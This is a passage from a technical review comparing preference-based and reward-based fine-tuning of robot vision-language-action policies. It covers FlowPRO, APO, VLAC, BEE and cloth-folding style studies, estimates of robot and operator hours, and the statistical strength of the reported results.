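The result favours the contrast on that question, by 2 to 7 points per task. Even so, the two methods may not have had the same information. FlowPRO trains on a constructed recovery movement from each failed state it uses. According to the appendix, the RECAP baseline trains on a failed state only together with the failed action, so it learns that the action was bad without an example of a better one from that state. The appendix also describes an optional RECAP setting that strengthens the effect of the positive mark. A team with more interest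 in the baseline might have tuned RECAP further.

The larger omission is that the baseline could not discover a good technique by accident and reinforce it, as π∗0.6 could when it practiced and learned from its own better-than-usual attempts. In FlowPRO's experiment, every positive example came from a person or from software that extended a person's movement.

A fair test of the two routes would give each the same amount of operator time. One policy would learn from operators rewinding and correcting the robot, and the other would learn by practising, with people only resetting the scene and labelling results. Physical Intelligence's RLT would be a natural choice for the second policy if the task were plugging in a USB lamp, because it has already learned to insert an Ethernet connector.

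### A correction is more than a comparison

FlowPRO's pairs also contain far more information than a preference label. Picking the better of two attempts supplies one bit, while a three-second correction supplies 3,000 numbers describing what the robot should have done (150 steps, each with 20 numbers covering both arms). These numbers are highly correlated, but the correction still shows the policy a movement it might never have produced itself.

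In the ablation, imitating only the good half of the data already reached 90% at familiar positions. So FlowPRO's 99% on the full packing task does not indicate what a user could achieve by choosing between videos of the robot's own attempts. FlowPRO also requires an operator who can do the task by remote control, which rules out some of the people whose preferences a household robot would need to learn.

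Rewinding could be used to test whether comparisons improve the policy without demonstrations. After returning to the earlier state, the robot could try twice without help, and the operator could choose the better attempt. The two attempts would share a starting point, and neither would be a demonstration. If training on such pairs with FlowPRO's loss still improved the policy, the improvement would come from the comparison.

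The operator can stop a rollout for any reason, including rough handling in an attempt that would have succeeded. The procedure could therefore, in principle, improve how the robot performs a task as well as whether it succeeds. Wu and colleagues report only success and completion time, so this is untested.

### Action Preference Optimization: labels without rewinding

Restoring the scene takes effort and is sometimes impossible, for example after the robot has spilled something. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids it. An operator takes over during a rollout and helps the robot finish from its current state. The software marks the policy's last 10 actions before the takeover as bad, and all other actions, including the operator's, as good.

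This method, Action Preference Optimization (APO), needs no pairs. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss developed for language models that learns from good and bad labels on single outputs. If r is the log-ratio of an action's probability under the current and reference policies, training maximises

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z)\ \text{ for a good action},\qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(z-r)\ \text{ for a bad one}$$

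Here z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the two policies. Training pushes r above z for good actions and below z for bad ones.

APO's own contribution is how it chooses the weights λ. A standard loss on OpenVLA's action bins treats a neighbouring bin and one at the far end of the range as equally wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore convert the policy's output back into a movement and measure how far it is from the recorded action. A good action gets more weight when the policy's output is far from it, and a bad action when the output is close to it.

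The team first tested APO on four simulated tasks, with OpenVLA as the base policy and 50 intervention rollouts per task. They then tested it on a real arm that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, with 100 demonstrations and 20 intervention rollouts. The table gives average success rates in percent. The last column averages three tests, in which the team changed the stick's position, its colour or the tablecloth.

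| Method | Simulation | Real arm, as trained | Real arm, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40.5 | 65 | 20 |
| DAgger | 39.0 | 65 | 15 |
| TPO | 41.5 | 75 | 35 |
| APO | 48.0 | 85 | 47 |

Each real-robot test had only 20 attempts, so APO's lead over TPO under the training conditions is 17 successes against 15. Over all four real-robot conditions, APO succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts, TPO in 36 and the base policy in 25. APO's lead over the base policy is convincing, but its lead over TPO could be due to chance.

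In simulation, the team also tested Sirius, which imitates interventions with extra weight and reached 39.5%. KTO without the new weights averaged 44.5% over the four tasks, although the paper prints the average as 43.5%. The weights therefore added 3.5 points. DPO scored 37.0%, below the base policy, but the team made its bad examples by adding random noise to the policy's actions, so DPO never trained on the robot's real mistakes.

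The results also bear on forgetting. For three of the simulated tasks, the team changed the object's position, the background or the texture, and trained on 20 intervention rollouts from the new scene together with 20 old demonstrations. Back in the original scenes, DAgger's average success had dropped from 39.3% to 30.7%, while APO's had risen to 45.3%. Plain KTO, whose loss includes a reference policy that DAgger's lacks, stayed at 39.3%. This fits FlowPRO's evidence that such an anchor matters when new data is scarce.

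APO's lead over DAgger may partly reflect how often each method saw the corrections. APO's batches contained 50% expert actions, 25% human interventions and 25% failures, a mix the paper presents as a way to stabilise preference training. If DAgger did not use a similar mix, it had the same disadvantage as the plain DAgger baseline in FlowPRO, where better mixing alone added 5.5 points.

APO's labels are cruder than FlowPRO's pairs. The real arm received 20 commands a second, so 10 actions cover half a second. If the operator reacts a second too late, the software marks the actual mistake as good and the movements after it as bad. It also marks a poor grasp as good if the grasp causes trouble only much later. FlowPRO avoids both errors by letting the operator choose where the mistake began, but someone has to put the objects back each time.

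## Robot hours and human hours

Success rates don't measure the work of putting objects back or several other demands on time and resources. Reducing these demands was part of the original case for preference training. GRAPE avoided reinforcement learning partly on the expectation that it would need too many rollouts. Other teams have since trained VLAs with rewards on physical robots, and their records can be used to test that expectation.

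HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine, 2024) is the forerunner of this work. It trains a small network for one task directly on the robot, starting from demonstrations, and an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. The network has to learn the task almost from nothing, whereas more recent systems start from a pretrained VLA that already has some skill.

### VLAC: practice with a learned progress score

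In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter VLA policy on nearly 100 demonstrations, then updated the policy itself with PPO as it practiced on real robots. A separate eight-billion-parameter model supplied the reward. Both models use the VLAC architecture.

The reward model takes two camera images and a description of the task, and estimates how much closer the second image is to completion. Its training labels come from the order of frames in videos of successful attempts. For a video of length T, with one frame at time i and another Δt later, the label is

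$$c=\frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a 20-second video, the step from second 5 to second 8 covers 3 of the remaining 15 seconds, so the label is +20%. Swapping the two frames gives −3/12, or −25%. The formula avoids labeling frames by hand, but it assumes that a good attempt makes steady progress. The team used more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of public robot data. The reward model also decides when the task is finished.

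The robot practised scooping rice, unfolding a mat, moving a bowl onto a plate, and sweeping rubbish into a bin. Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. With no human help after the initial demonstrations, the robot reached final success rates of 100% for rice, 80% each for the mat and the bowl, and 90% for sweeping. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so a measured 90% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

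One robot would take about 77 minutes to make 200 attempts, excluding resets, at the pace measured in a separate test on the bowl task. In that test, eight robots made 64 attempts each in 24.6 minutes, or about 23 seconds per attempt. The eight robots reached 80% success sooner than a single robot but used more robot time in total, needing 512 attempts between them compared with roughly 150 for the single robot. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the differing backgrounds around the robots, which they say make the policy harder to learn.

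The team also tried three kinds of human help. Operators recorded extra demonstrations of situations the policy handled badly (93% average final success), reset the robot to states where it often failed (90%), or demonstrated what to do from those states (98%). Unassisted practice averaged 88%. The paper prints 95% for the targeted resets, but the four rates it lists average 90%. The team estimates that human help made practice about 50% more efficient, but doesn't report how many hours the operators spent. They warn that a policy that goes too long without a success can deteriorate beyond recovery, so unassisted practice needs a reasonably good starting policy.

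Software errors can also add to robot hours. The fast program that generated the robot's actions calculated their probabilities differently from the training program, so the ratio between the two ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 even when the policy hadn't changed. PPO's clipping made about 60% of the data unusable until the team recalculated the probabilities before training. This would waste computing time in a simulator, but on a robot it could more than double the practice needed.

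### BEE: using corrections as a constraint

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), mostly at the robotics company AgiBot, used even fewer attempts in *BEE*. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task and then froze it. Like RLT, BEE trains a critic and a small actor that adjusts the VLA's movements. It adds two small networks that learn how to use human corrections. The team trained all of this on one consumer graphics card.

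For each correction, BEE stores both what the VLA proposed and what the operator did instead. A correction model learns to predict the operator's movement in each direction or joint, and how much operators vary there. If a is the adjusted movement, â the predicted human movement and σ the predicted variation, the distance between policy and operator is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\frac{a_j-\hat a_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

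where D is the number of values in the movement. Training uses RLT's objective but also pushes ρ below a limit, 0.3 in the phone-charging task.

Suppose operators agree closely about one joint (σ = 0.1) and less about another (σ = 0.3), and the policy is 0.15 away from the predicted correction on both. The joints contribute 2.25 and 0.25, so ρ is 1.25, well over the limit. Moving the first joint to within 0.05 lowers ρ to 0.25. The policy can then satisfy the constraint while using the second joint to search for a better movement than the operator's.

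The comparison included RLT and DSRL. DSRL also leaves the VLA frozen, and learns which random noise to feed into it, since different noise produces different movements. Each method had 90 attempts per real task. For BEE and RLT, about 20 were corrected attempts collected beforehand and 70 took place during training. DSRL takes no human corrections, so it used all 90 for its own practice. Each method had half as many attempts on the simulated task.

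The table gives success rates and the share of training steps that the operator controlled, all in percent.

| Task | SFT | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Operator control, RLT | Operator control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Snack hanging | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
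| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| **Average** | **38.8** | **42.1** | **57.5** | **91.2** | **49.0** | **30.5** |

BEE succeeded in 51 of 60 snack-hanging trials, compared with 13 for RLT, a gap far too large to be chance. But for phone charging and cloth aligning, the team trained and tested only the final, delicate stage, so the 91.2% average is not a success rate for complete tasks.

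The budget was also very small for RLT, whose developers had used 400 to 1,000 attempts per task. With about three times as much online data, RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging. Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of RLT because no public code existed, and they may not have tuned it as well as its developers would have. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast each method learns than of how well it can eventually perform.

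HIL-SERL, which trains a policy without a VLA, failed every trial of snack hanging and bowl placing, even though the operator was in control for more than 90% of its training. Tens of attempts are too few for such a policy to learn tasks this long, so although these failures don't mean that HIL-SERL fails in general, they do show how much the VLA contributes.

### How much of the practice was the robot's own

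BEE used only ninety attempts, but a person controlled the robot for some of that time. In cloth aligning, the operator controlled about two-thirds of the online training steps. In snack hanging, the starting policy never succeeded, so a reward alone would have given it almost nothing to learn from. DSRL, which had only the reward, reached 13.3%. BEE's small budget is therefore evidence for combining rewards with corrections, but it does not show that a VLA can learn a new skill in an hour from success labels alone.

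*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for unassisted practice. They fine-tuned π0 on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and used a success reward to train a small network that adjusts its actions. On a real arm, the combined system reached 100% success at picking up a cube and inserting a peg within two hours of training, with no interventions.

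The trained policy then recorded 200 successful attempts by itself, and the team fine-tuned π0 on them. This version of π0 picked up the cube in all 30 trials, while π0 fine-tuned on human demonstrations picked it up in 10. The human demonstrations hadn't covered cases where the cube ended up in a corner and the gripper got stuck. In this case, practice took robot time but saved operator time because the robot produced the extra demonstrations.

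Harder tasks took longer. Xiao and colleagues divided the installation of a graphics card into four stages and spent up to eight hours training on each. To avoid resets, they arranged the stages in a loop that ended with the robot unplugging the card and putting it back on the table. This added set-up work, because the loop needed a trained classifier to recognise when each stage was complete.

### A budget in hours

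Published studies contain enough data to roughly estimate the robot and human hours needed for six ways of adapting a policy. Few of the studies report how much time people spent, so some of the estimates depend on assumptions.

- **GRAPE:** An average rollout took 142 steps after SFT. At an assumed five commands a second, 75 rollouts take 75 × 142 ÷ 5 = 2,130 seconds, or 0.6 hours, across 15 tasks.
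- **FlowPRO:** The pen-cap task used 161 corrections over three rounds. If one attempt in three needed correcting and each lasted 30 seconds, the robot made 483 attempts in 4 hours. At a minute per correction, including restoring the scene, the corrections took another 2.7 hours.
- **RECAP:** Two iterations of 300 T-shirt rollouts, each limited to 200 seconds, take at most 600 × 200 = 120,000 seconds, or 33 robot-hours. This total is for four robots together, so each worked for about 8 hours.
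- **VLAC:** At 23 seconds each, 200 attempts take 1.3 hours.
- **BEE:** The tasks last 30 to 60 seconds, so 90 attempts take at most 1.5 hours. In snack hanging, the operator controlled 17% of up to 70 minutes of online training, or 12 minutes. Full control of the 20 earlier attempts would add up to 20 minutes.
- **PPO in simulation:** PPO overtook SFT on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 steps. A robot carrying out five commands a second would need 22 hours. If an attempt took 40 steps, that would be 10,000 attempts.

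In the table, an asterisk marks an estimate that depends on an assumed rate or duration. The figures exclude the initial demonstrations and the final tests.

| Method and task | Robot time | Operator at the controls | Labelling | Resets | Reward or ranking set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE, 15 tasks | 0.6 h* | None | None, software ranks the rollouts | 75 | Stages, costs and tolerances for each task |
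| FlowPRO, pen cap | 4 h*, plus corrections | 2.7 h* | Part of each correction | 483*, plus 161 partway through | None |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | Up to 33 h | None | 600 labels, 10 h* at a minute each | Up to 600 | Definition of success, failure penalty |
| VLAC, one task, unassisted | 1.3 h* | None | None, a model scores progress | 200 | Task description, plus a reward model trained in advance |
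| BEE, snack hanging | Up to 1.5 h | Up to 0.5 h* | A button press at each success | 90 | Definition of success |
| PPO, if moved from simulation to a robot | 22 h* | None | 10,000 attempts* to check | 10,000* | A way to detect grasping and placing |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ in difficulty. But practice with a reward need not take more robot time than preference training. BEE took 1.5 hours, less than the estimate for FlowPRO, and VLAC took little more than an hour. Long tasks can take much more robot time. By the same calculation, RECAP's box task took 1,920 rollouts of up to 600 seconds each, or as much as 320 robot-hours.

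PPO's run in simulation was long partly because its task was broad and partly because of the algorithm. VLAC also used PPO, but its robots practised one task in one place and received a progress score at each step instead of the sparse reward used in simulation.

Resets can take longer than practice. If each reset took 30 seconds, VLAC's 200 resets would take 1.7 hours, compared with 1.3 hours of robot movement, and the 10,000 resets for PPO would take 83 hours. RECAP's T-shirt task may need fewer than one reset per attempt, because the robot takes each item from a basket and one refill could be enough for several attempts.

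Time at the controls also understates the operator's work. In BEE and FlowPRO, someone has to watch the robot throughout practice, ready to take over. Assuming the same 30-second resets, BEE's snack task takes about 2.3 hours of a person's time, and FlowPRO's pen-cap task takes nearly 11. RECAP's T-shirt policy practised without interventions, but resetting and labelling could still take a person up to 15 hours.

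For most of these methods, collecting the demonstrations for SFT took substantial time before preference optimization or reinforcement learning began. BEE's 200 to 900 demonstrations per task would take between 1.7 and 15 hours to record at 30 to 60 seconds each, while its online training used at most 90 minutes of robot time. A team that already has those demonstrations needs much less additional time than one starting with only the pretrained VLA.

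### The cost of testing

Measuring a policy often takes more robot time than adapting it. FlowPRO's main comparison tested five methods on four tasks, starting from two VLAs, which makes 40 combinations. With 300 attempts per combination, the test required 12,000 rollouts. The average completion times for the 40 combinations add up to 1,304 seconds, so the rollouts took 1,304 × 300 = 391,200 seconds, or about 109 robot-hours. Resets at 30 seconds each would add another 100 hours.

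The paper's appendix instead implies 100 attempts per combination, which would reduce the total to 4,000 attempts and 36 hours. Even 36 hours is several times the estimated practice time for the pen-cap task. GRAPE also used far more robot attempts to test its four policies than to collect preferences, 1,200 compared with 75.

Small tests are quick but cannot reliably distinguish a good policy from a slightly better one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 95%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 430 attempts with each policy. At 30 seconds per attempt, testing two policies would take around seven hours, not counting resets. The testing time is the same whether the policies were trained on preference comparisons or task rewards, and it helps explain why so many published leads could be due to chance.

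### What the signal changes and what the data source changes

The signal mainly determines the labelling and set-up work. Automation can reduce the work of labelling successes or comparing attempts, but it adds set-up work. For cloth aligning, BEE replaced the operator's labelling button with software that measures how much the cloth overlaps its target. GRAPE's automatic ranking needed tolerances and prompts.

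The work of setting up a general reward model can serve many tasks, as it did with VLAC, but users still have to check the model. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on videos from 24 sources to rate a robot's progress in steps of 0.1. On held-out examples, its estimate was within 0.2 of the label only 51% of the time. The labels were based on elapsed time in the video, so some of the error may come from the labels. The scores still helped when the team trained policies with PPO in simulation, although rewards based on the simulator's own information worked better.

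Robot time and resets depend more on where the data comes from. PPO needs new attempts throughout training, while RECAP and BEE can reuse stored ones. A preference method that collected new pairs as often as PPO collects batches would need a similar amount of robot time, because it needs rollouts to compare. GRAPE's preference stage took little robot time because it used five rollouts per task.

Freezing the VLA's weights also saves time, and it works with either preferences or task rewards. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each movement from a human correction with one the frozen policy generates from the same starting situation, then trains a separate preference model on these pairs. While the robot is working, this model nudges the VLA's movement towards what the operators preferred. On four real insertion tasks, average success rose from 69% to 90.5% without any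 task reward.

This method should also avoid FlowPRO's need to rewind the robot and restore the scene just to obtain the comparison, since the policy can generate its half of the pair in software. Somebody still has to supply the corrections, as in BEE. Operator time therefore depends on whether a method uses corrections, and both routes include methods that do.

Once a policy is reliable, the choice of training signal affects how much robot and human time practice takes. FlowPRO collects a correction when something goes wrong, so at a 95% success rate an operator might watch 20 attempts to find one failure. RECAP's reward includes time, so it can learn from the difference between a fast success and a slow one. A person could also compare two successes, but would have to watch both and decide which was better.

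## Folding clothes the way a user wants

Two people may fold the same trousers differently, and each may want a robot to do it their way. Both folds count as successes, so preference training seems well suited to the problem. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) tried it on real robots in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*. They argue that preferences about handling cloth are subtle and hard to put into words, so showing the robot what to do is more natural.

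The study's best method did better than plain imitation on every task. However, nobody compared two rollouts to train it, and the team scored the folds with written rules that could also have served as a reward. The study is therefore better evidence for a particular training loss than for the claim that policies can learn style only from comparisons.

### Three styles in rotating roles

The robots folded trousers, T-shirts and sleeves, each in three styles. A style is a sequence of places to grasp the cloth and places to put it down. Folding trousers required one arm, and folding T-shirts or sleeves required two. The robots used diffusion policies that took camera images as input and were much smaller than a VLA.

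To teach style 1, the team used 60 demonstrations of style 1 as the wanted behaviour and 60 of style 2 as the unwanted behaviour. They trained the reference policy on 100 demonstrations of style 3. They then rotated the roles, so every style was wanted in one experiment and unwanted in another. Rotating the roles suits the problem because none of the folds is wrong in itself.

Every method used the same 40 of the 60 demonstrations of the wanted behavior. For each method's other 20, an operator took over from the policy trained with that method on the first 40 and corrected its mistakes.

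### How unwanted demonstrations enter the loss

All the preference losses in the study score a movement by subtracting the current policy's denoising error from the reference policy's. This difference is the usual substitute for action probability, and training is meant to raise it for wanted movements and lower it for unwanted ones.

DPO takes one wanted and one unwanted movement and widens the gap between their scores. KTO, the loss that Action Preference Optimization adapted for OpenVLA, scores each movement separately. It passes the score through an S-shaped function, so each movement contributes between 0 and 1 to the total.

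This limit helps to avoid the flaw that made plain DPO collapse in FlowPRO's tests, where a policy could get worse at both the wanted and unwanted movements and still widen the gap between their scores. Suppose policy X scores −3 on a wanted movement and −5 on an unwanted one, while policy Y scores 0.5 and −0.5. DPO favours X because its gap is 2, compared with 1 for Y. With its baseline at zero, KTO favours Y because it gives Y an average value of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for X.

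Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) uses the same gap as DPO but compares each wanted movement with every unwanted one in the training batch. It gives more weight to pairs whose camera images look alike. If a wanted movement is compared with two unwanted ones whose image similarities to it are 0.9 and 0.6, those pairs get 88% and 12% of the weight under the study's settings.

The team's own method, RKO, combines the last two. It labels each movement separately, as KTO does, and gives extra weight to wanted and unwanted movements that occur in similar-looking scenes. The first grasp on a flat garment is probably one such case, since the camera images look much the same whichever fold comes next. The extra weighting partly makes up for the lack of true pairs from a shared starting point.

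### Results over nine folds

Moletta and colleagues scored each run by how many of the style's grasps and placements the robot completed correctly, with 1 for a full fold. The table gives each policy's average score over ten runs of each task.

| Task | Imitation | DPO | RPO | KTO | RKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers, style 1 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.790 | 0.860 | 0.910 |
| Trousers, style 2 | 0.667 | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.650 | 0.760 |
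| Trousers, style 3 | 0.453 | 0.590 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Sleeves, style 1 | 0.510 | 0.570 | 0.455 | 0.730 | 0.715 |
| Sleeves, style 2 | 0.563 | 0.350 | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.695 |
| Sleeves, style 3 | 0.626 | 0.460 | 0.690 | 0.730 | 0.695 |
| T-shirt, style 1 | 0.496 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.595 | 0.605 |
| T-shirt, style 2 | 0.453 | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| T-shirt, style 3 | 0.593 | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.695 | 0.660 |
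| **Average** | **0.562** | **0.554** | **0.612** | **0.664** | **0.690** |

RKO beat imitation on all nine tasks. DPO scored lower than imitation on four of them, including the second sleeve style (0.350 against 0.563), and its average over all nine was slightly lower. The paper claims that preference methods in general consistently beat imitation, but its results support this only for RKO.

DPO doesn't penalize a policy for getting worse at both movements, which may explain some of this. The team also chose which saved version of each preference policy to test by the gap between its scores on wanted and unwanted demonstrations. A policy that is getting worse at both can have a large gap, so this rule could have picked a poor version of the DPO policy.

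Scores varied widely between runs. For the first trousers style, the standard deviation was 0.166 for RKO and 0.377 for imitation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.377 means that some runs went almost perfectly and others failed early. With ten runs each, the 0.209 gap between the two methods has a standard error of about 0.13, so it could be due to chance. So could RKO's lead on each of the other eight tasks.

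The nine leads are more convincing together than individually. If RKO and imitation were equally good, one of them would win all nine tasks about once in 256 tries, and RKO's average lead of 0.13 is about 2.7 times its standard error. The standard error accounts for variation between runs but not for chance differences in training, because the team appears to have tested only one trained policy per method and task.

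A second experiment varied the number of wanted demonstrations from 20 to 95 on one trousers style and one sleeve style. With only 20 trousers demonstrations, RKO did worst of all the methods, and the robot often strayed into positions it had no data for. Removing the similarity weights lowered RKO's scores. The team counted any score of at least 0.75 as a success and estimated the probability that RKO was better than imitation. It was 87% for trousers and 70.1% for sleeves, which is fairly weak evidence, particularly for sleeves.

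### What the gain over imitation measures

The preference policies learned from 88 minutes of recorded trouser folding, compared with 24 for the imitation policy. The imitation policy started from a policy for a separate folding task and trained on the 60 wanted demonstrations, at 24 seconds each. The preference policies also used the 60 unwanted demonstrations, and they started from a reference policy trained on 100 more demonstrations of the same garment. RKO's lead could come partly from this extra data. The data was not enough by itself, because DPO had it too and gained nothing on average. The missing test is to train the reference policy to imitate the 60 wanted demonstrations.

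It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better matching the wanted style, because a robot loses points for dropping the trousers as well as for folding them the wrong way. Moletta and colleagues report that most failures happened when the robot reached a position unlike any in its data, often after an imprecise approach or a wrong first movement. The imitation policy was trained only on the wanted style for that garment, so its lower scores may reflect clumsier folding rather than a different style.

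Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, measured task completion separately from whether the robot used the requested style. A real robot arm had to push a bowl past an obstacle, passing either close to it or far from it, and play a billiards shot either directly or off the cushion. One VLA, trained on demonstrations that mixed both styles without labels, completed 36 of 40 attempts but used the requested style in only 21, about as many as chance would give.

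Their own method added the name of the style to each demonstration's instruction. A recognition network trained on earlier tasks with labelled styles supplied the names, so nobody had to label the new demonstrations. The resulting policy completed 38 attempts and followed the requested style in 37. In simulation, when the same starting policy was trained without labels, the robot followed the requested style about half the time for two kinds of style, placement and grasp height. With labels, it did so 83% of the time for placement and 90% for grasp height.

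This policy learned style by imitation, without ranking. Hong and colleagues point out that neither "grasp low" nor "grasp high" is better, and each is correct when someone asks for it. *TacStyle* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots with touch sensors. Its training data includes a description of each demonstration's style in absolute terms, and the user later asks for a style in words. The drawback of this approach is that someone has to demonstrate every style the robot will offer. Hong and colleagues' method also limits the user to a fixed list of style names.

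### A reward could have described the folds

In the cloth study, the labels were based on the folding style the operator intended to demonstrate. Nobody compared two attempts and chose the better one. Training with preference losses on these good and bad examples is useful, but it didn't include any human judgement of the robot's own folding.

The scoring rules also suggest that these preferences were not hard to articulate. The team drew each style as a set of grasp and placement locations and assigned a score to each step. A person or a camera system could have scored every practice rollout the same way, and a reinforcement learning method could have maximised that score. Moletta and colleagues did not include such a method, so their results cannot show whether preference training teaches a folding style better than reinforcement learning does.

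Practice alone would have started poorly from the reference policy, which had been trained only on a different fold and might never have produced the wanted one. Demonstrations solve that problem, because the imitation policies already averaged between 0.45 and 0.70 and would have produced plenty of partial and complete folds to reward. The collar test with π∗0.6 had already shown that success labels can teach a policy one such detail once someone states the rule.

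The styles in Hong and colleagues' study were also measurable. In simulation, a path counted as staying well clear of the obstacle if it bent more than 15.01 cm away from a straight line. A rule like that can be used as a reward as easily as a test.

### Ties between success labels

There is a better argument for comparisons, and it doesn't depend on this study. A success label gives the same value to every success and the same value to every failure. If a policy succeeds with probability p, two independent rollouts get the same label with probability

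$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Success labels become less useful for improving a policy as the policy gets better. Two independent rollouts get the same label half the time at 50% success, and 90.5% of the time at 95% success. Among 100 rollouts with 95 successes, only 475 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain one success and one failure. Nearly all the other pairs contain two successes, which the label cannot rank however different they look.

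Very poor policies have the same problem, since the formula also gives 90.5% at 5% success. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, by Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), includes a simulated task with few complete successes in the stored data. The robot had to put bread and a can into the right boxes, in the right order, without dropping either. Two methods that used success labels reached 9% and 17%. Training on people's overall comparisons between rollouts reached 73%, or 79% with more comparisons. A person can see that placing the bread correctly and then dropping the can is better than dropping both, but both attempts get the same failure label.

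Like comparisons, grades can break ties between successful rollouts. Suppose people grade successes from 1 to 5 and use each grade equally often. At a 95% success rate, the chance that two rollouts get the same value falls from 90.5% with success-or-failure scoring to 18%. A time penalty also breaks ties, but only by speed.

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used grades to train a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables, although comparisons seem a clear fit for a task where quality depends on how thin, even and continuous the peel is. One expert sorted the peel's thickness into one of six categories twice a second and gave each stroke an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict these scores. The team then trained a small network to correct the original policy's movements, imitating the better-scored parts of the demonstrations more strongly.

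The paper calls this preference-based fine-tuning, but the expert scored each attempt individually rather than comparing attempts. Performance improved by up to 40%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each fine-tuning comparison had only five trials. The procedure shows how absolute scores can be used to train a policy to meet a subjective standard.

Ties also waste information in testing. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Success* that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves can both have a success rate of zero. They found that finer progress scores can separate two policies with up to half as many trials as even an efficient test based on success labels. This favours the cloth study's step-by-step scoring and counts against reducing those scores to pass or fail for the probability estimates.

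### Recognising good behaviour without being able to define it

A person may recognise a good fold without being able to write a rule for it. Two driving studies suggest how hard it can be for people to describe what they prefer. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) describes a simulator experiment in which people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Over 80% chose the style they thought was theirs, but many were mistaken. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants reacted to changes in the car's distance from oncoming traffic, though they seemed to notice these changes only subconsciously.

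Such people could not have written the reward, and their own driving would have been a misleading demonstration, but they could still say which ride they preferred. The same may be true of a user who folds clothes carelessly but wants the robot to fold them neatly. This would be a problem for any method that learns preferences from what the user does.

People can name some qualities that they cannot measure, such as wrinkles or carefulness. Torne and colleagues designed Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) for such qualities. Annotators compared two rollouts side by side and chose the better one on each criterion separately, such as speed, smoothness or the quality of the second fold. In a task that involved putting toast on a plate, they wrote their own criteria and used 41 different labels. A reward model learned to score rollouts on each criterion, and a version of π0.5 learned to act on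 requested scores.

The table shows success rates on the real robot over 20 attempts for each method on each task. "Imitating successes" means training on the demonstrations plus the policy's successful rollouts. The single-comparison column shows the version with more comparisons.

| Task | Imitating successes | One overall comparison | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
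| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Setting a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Cube into a chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| **Average** | **37%** | **34%** | **75%** |

Training on people's judgments of which rollout was better overall worked no better than imitating the successful rollouts. Torne and colleagues explain that the question is often hard to answer, for example when one attempt drops the toast and another picks it up unhygienically, with the gripper instead of the spatula. Splitting the question into named criteria helped far more than collecting extra answers to the overall question. For the shorts, the overall version used 1,336 comparisons, while FPL used 239 pairs of rollouts, each judged on up to ten criteria. FPL's labels were also about 1.85 times faster to collect, because people could give several after watching a pair of videos once.

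The results with success labels fit the argument about ties. In the table-setting task, policies trained on success alone learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. However, the only success-based method tested on the real robot was this simple form of imitation. The team tested a method modelled on RECAP only in simulation, so the real-robot results don't show what RECAP could have done with a stricter definition of success.

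The annotators' standards also changed as the robot improved. At first they judged whether each fold happened, and later they looked at wrinkles and the final alignment. A team using success labels could tighten its definition of success too, but someone would have to notice that the old definition was no longer useful and rewrite it.

### Why a preference still implies a reward

A reward can still express style. If a person's choices between rollouts follow the Bradley–Terry model, every rollout has a reward, and the differences between rewards can be inferred from the choices. A reinforcement learning method given that reward would optimize for the same preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) relied on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated agents from people's choices between short clips, without access to a reward function.

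The reward may have to depend on the whole rollout. Reinforcement learning usually adds up a Markov reward, a score for each step that depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that Markov rewards cannot express some orderings of trajectories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the instruction "always go in the same direction" as an example. Under a Markov reward, if always going left and always going right are both optimal, then a policy that mixes the two must also be optimal, which defeats the instruction. A robot told to carry every plate past a vase on the same side, whichever side it starts with, would have this problem. Giving the reward a record of earlier trips would solve it.

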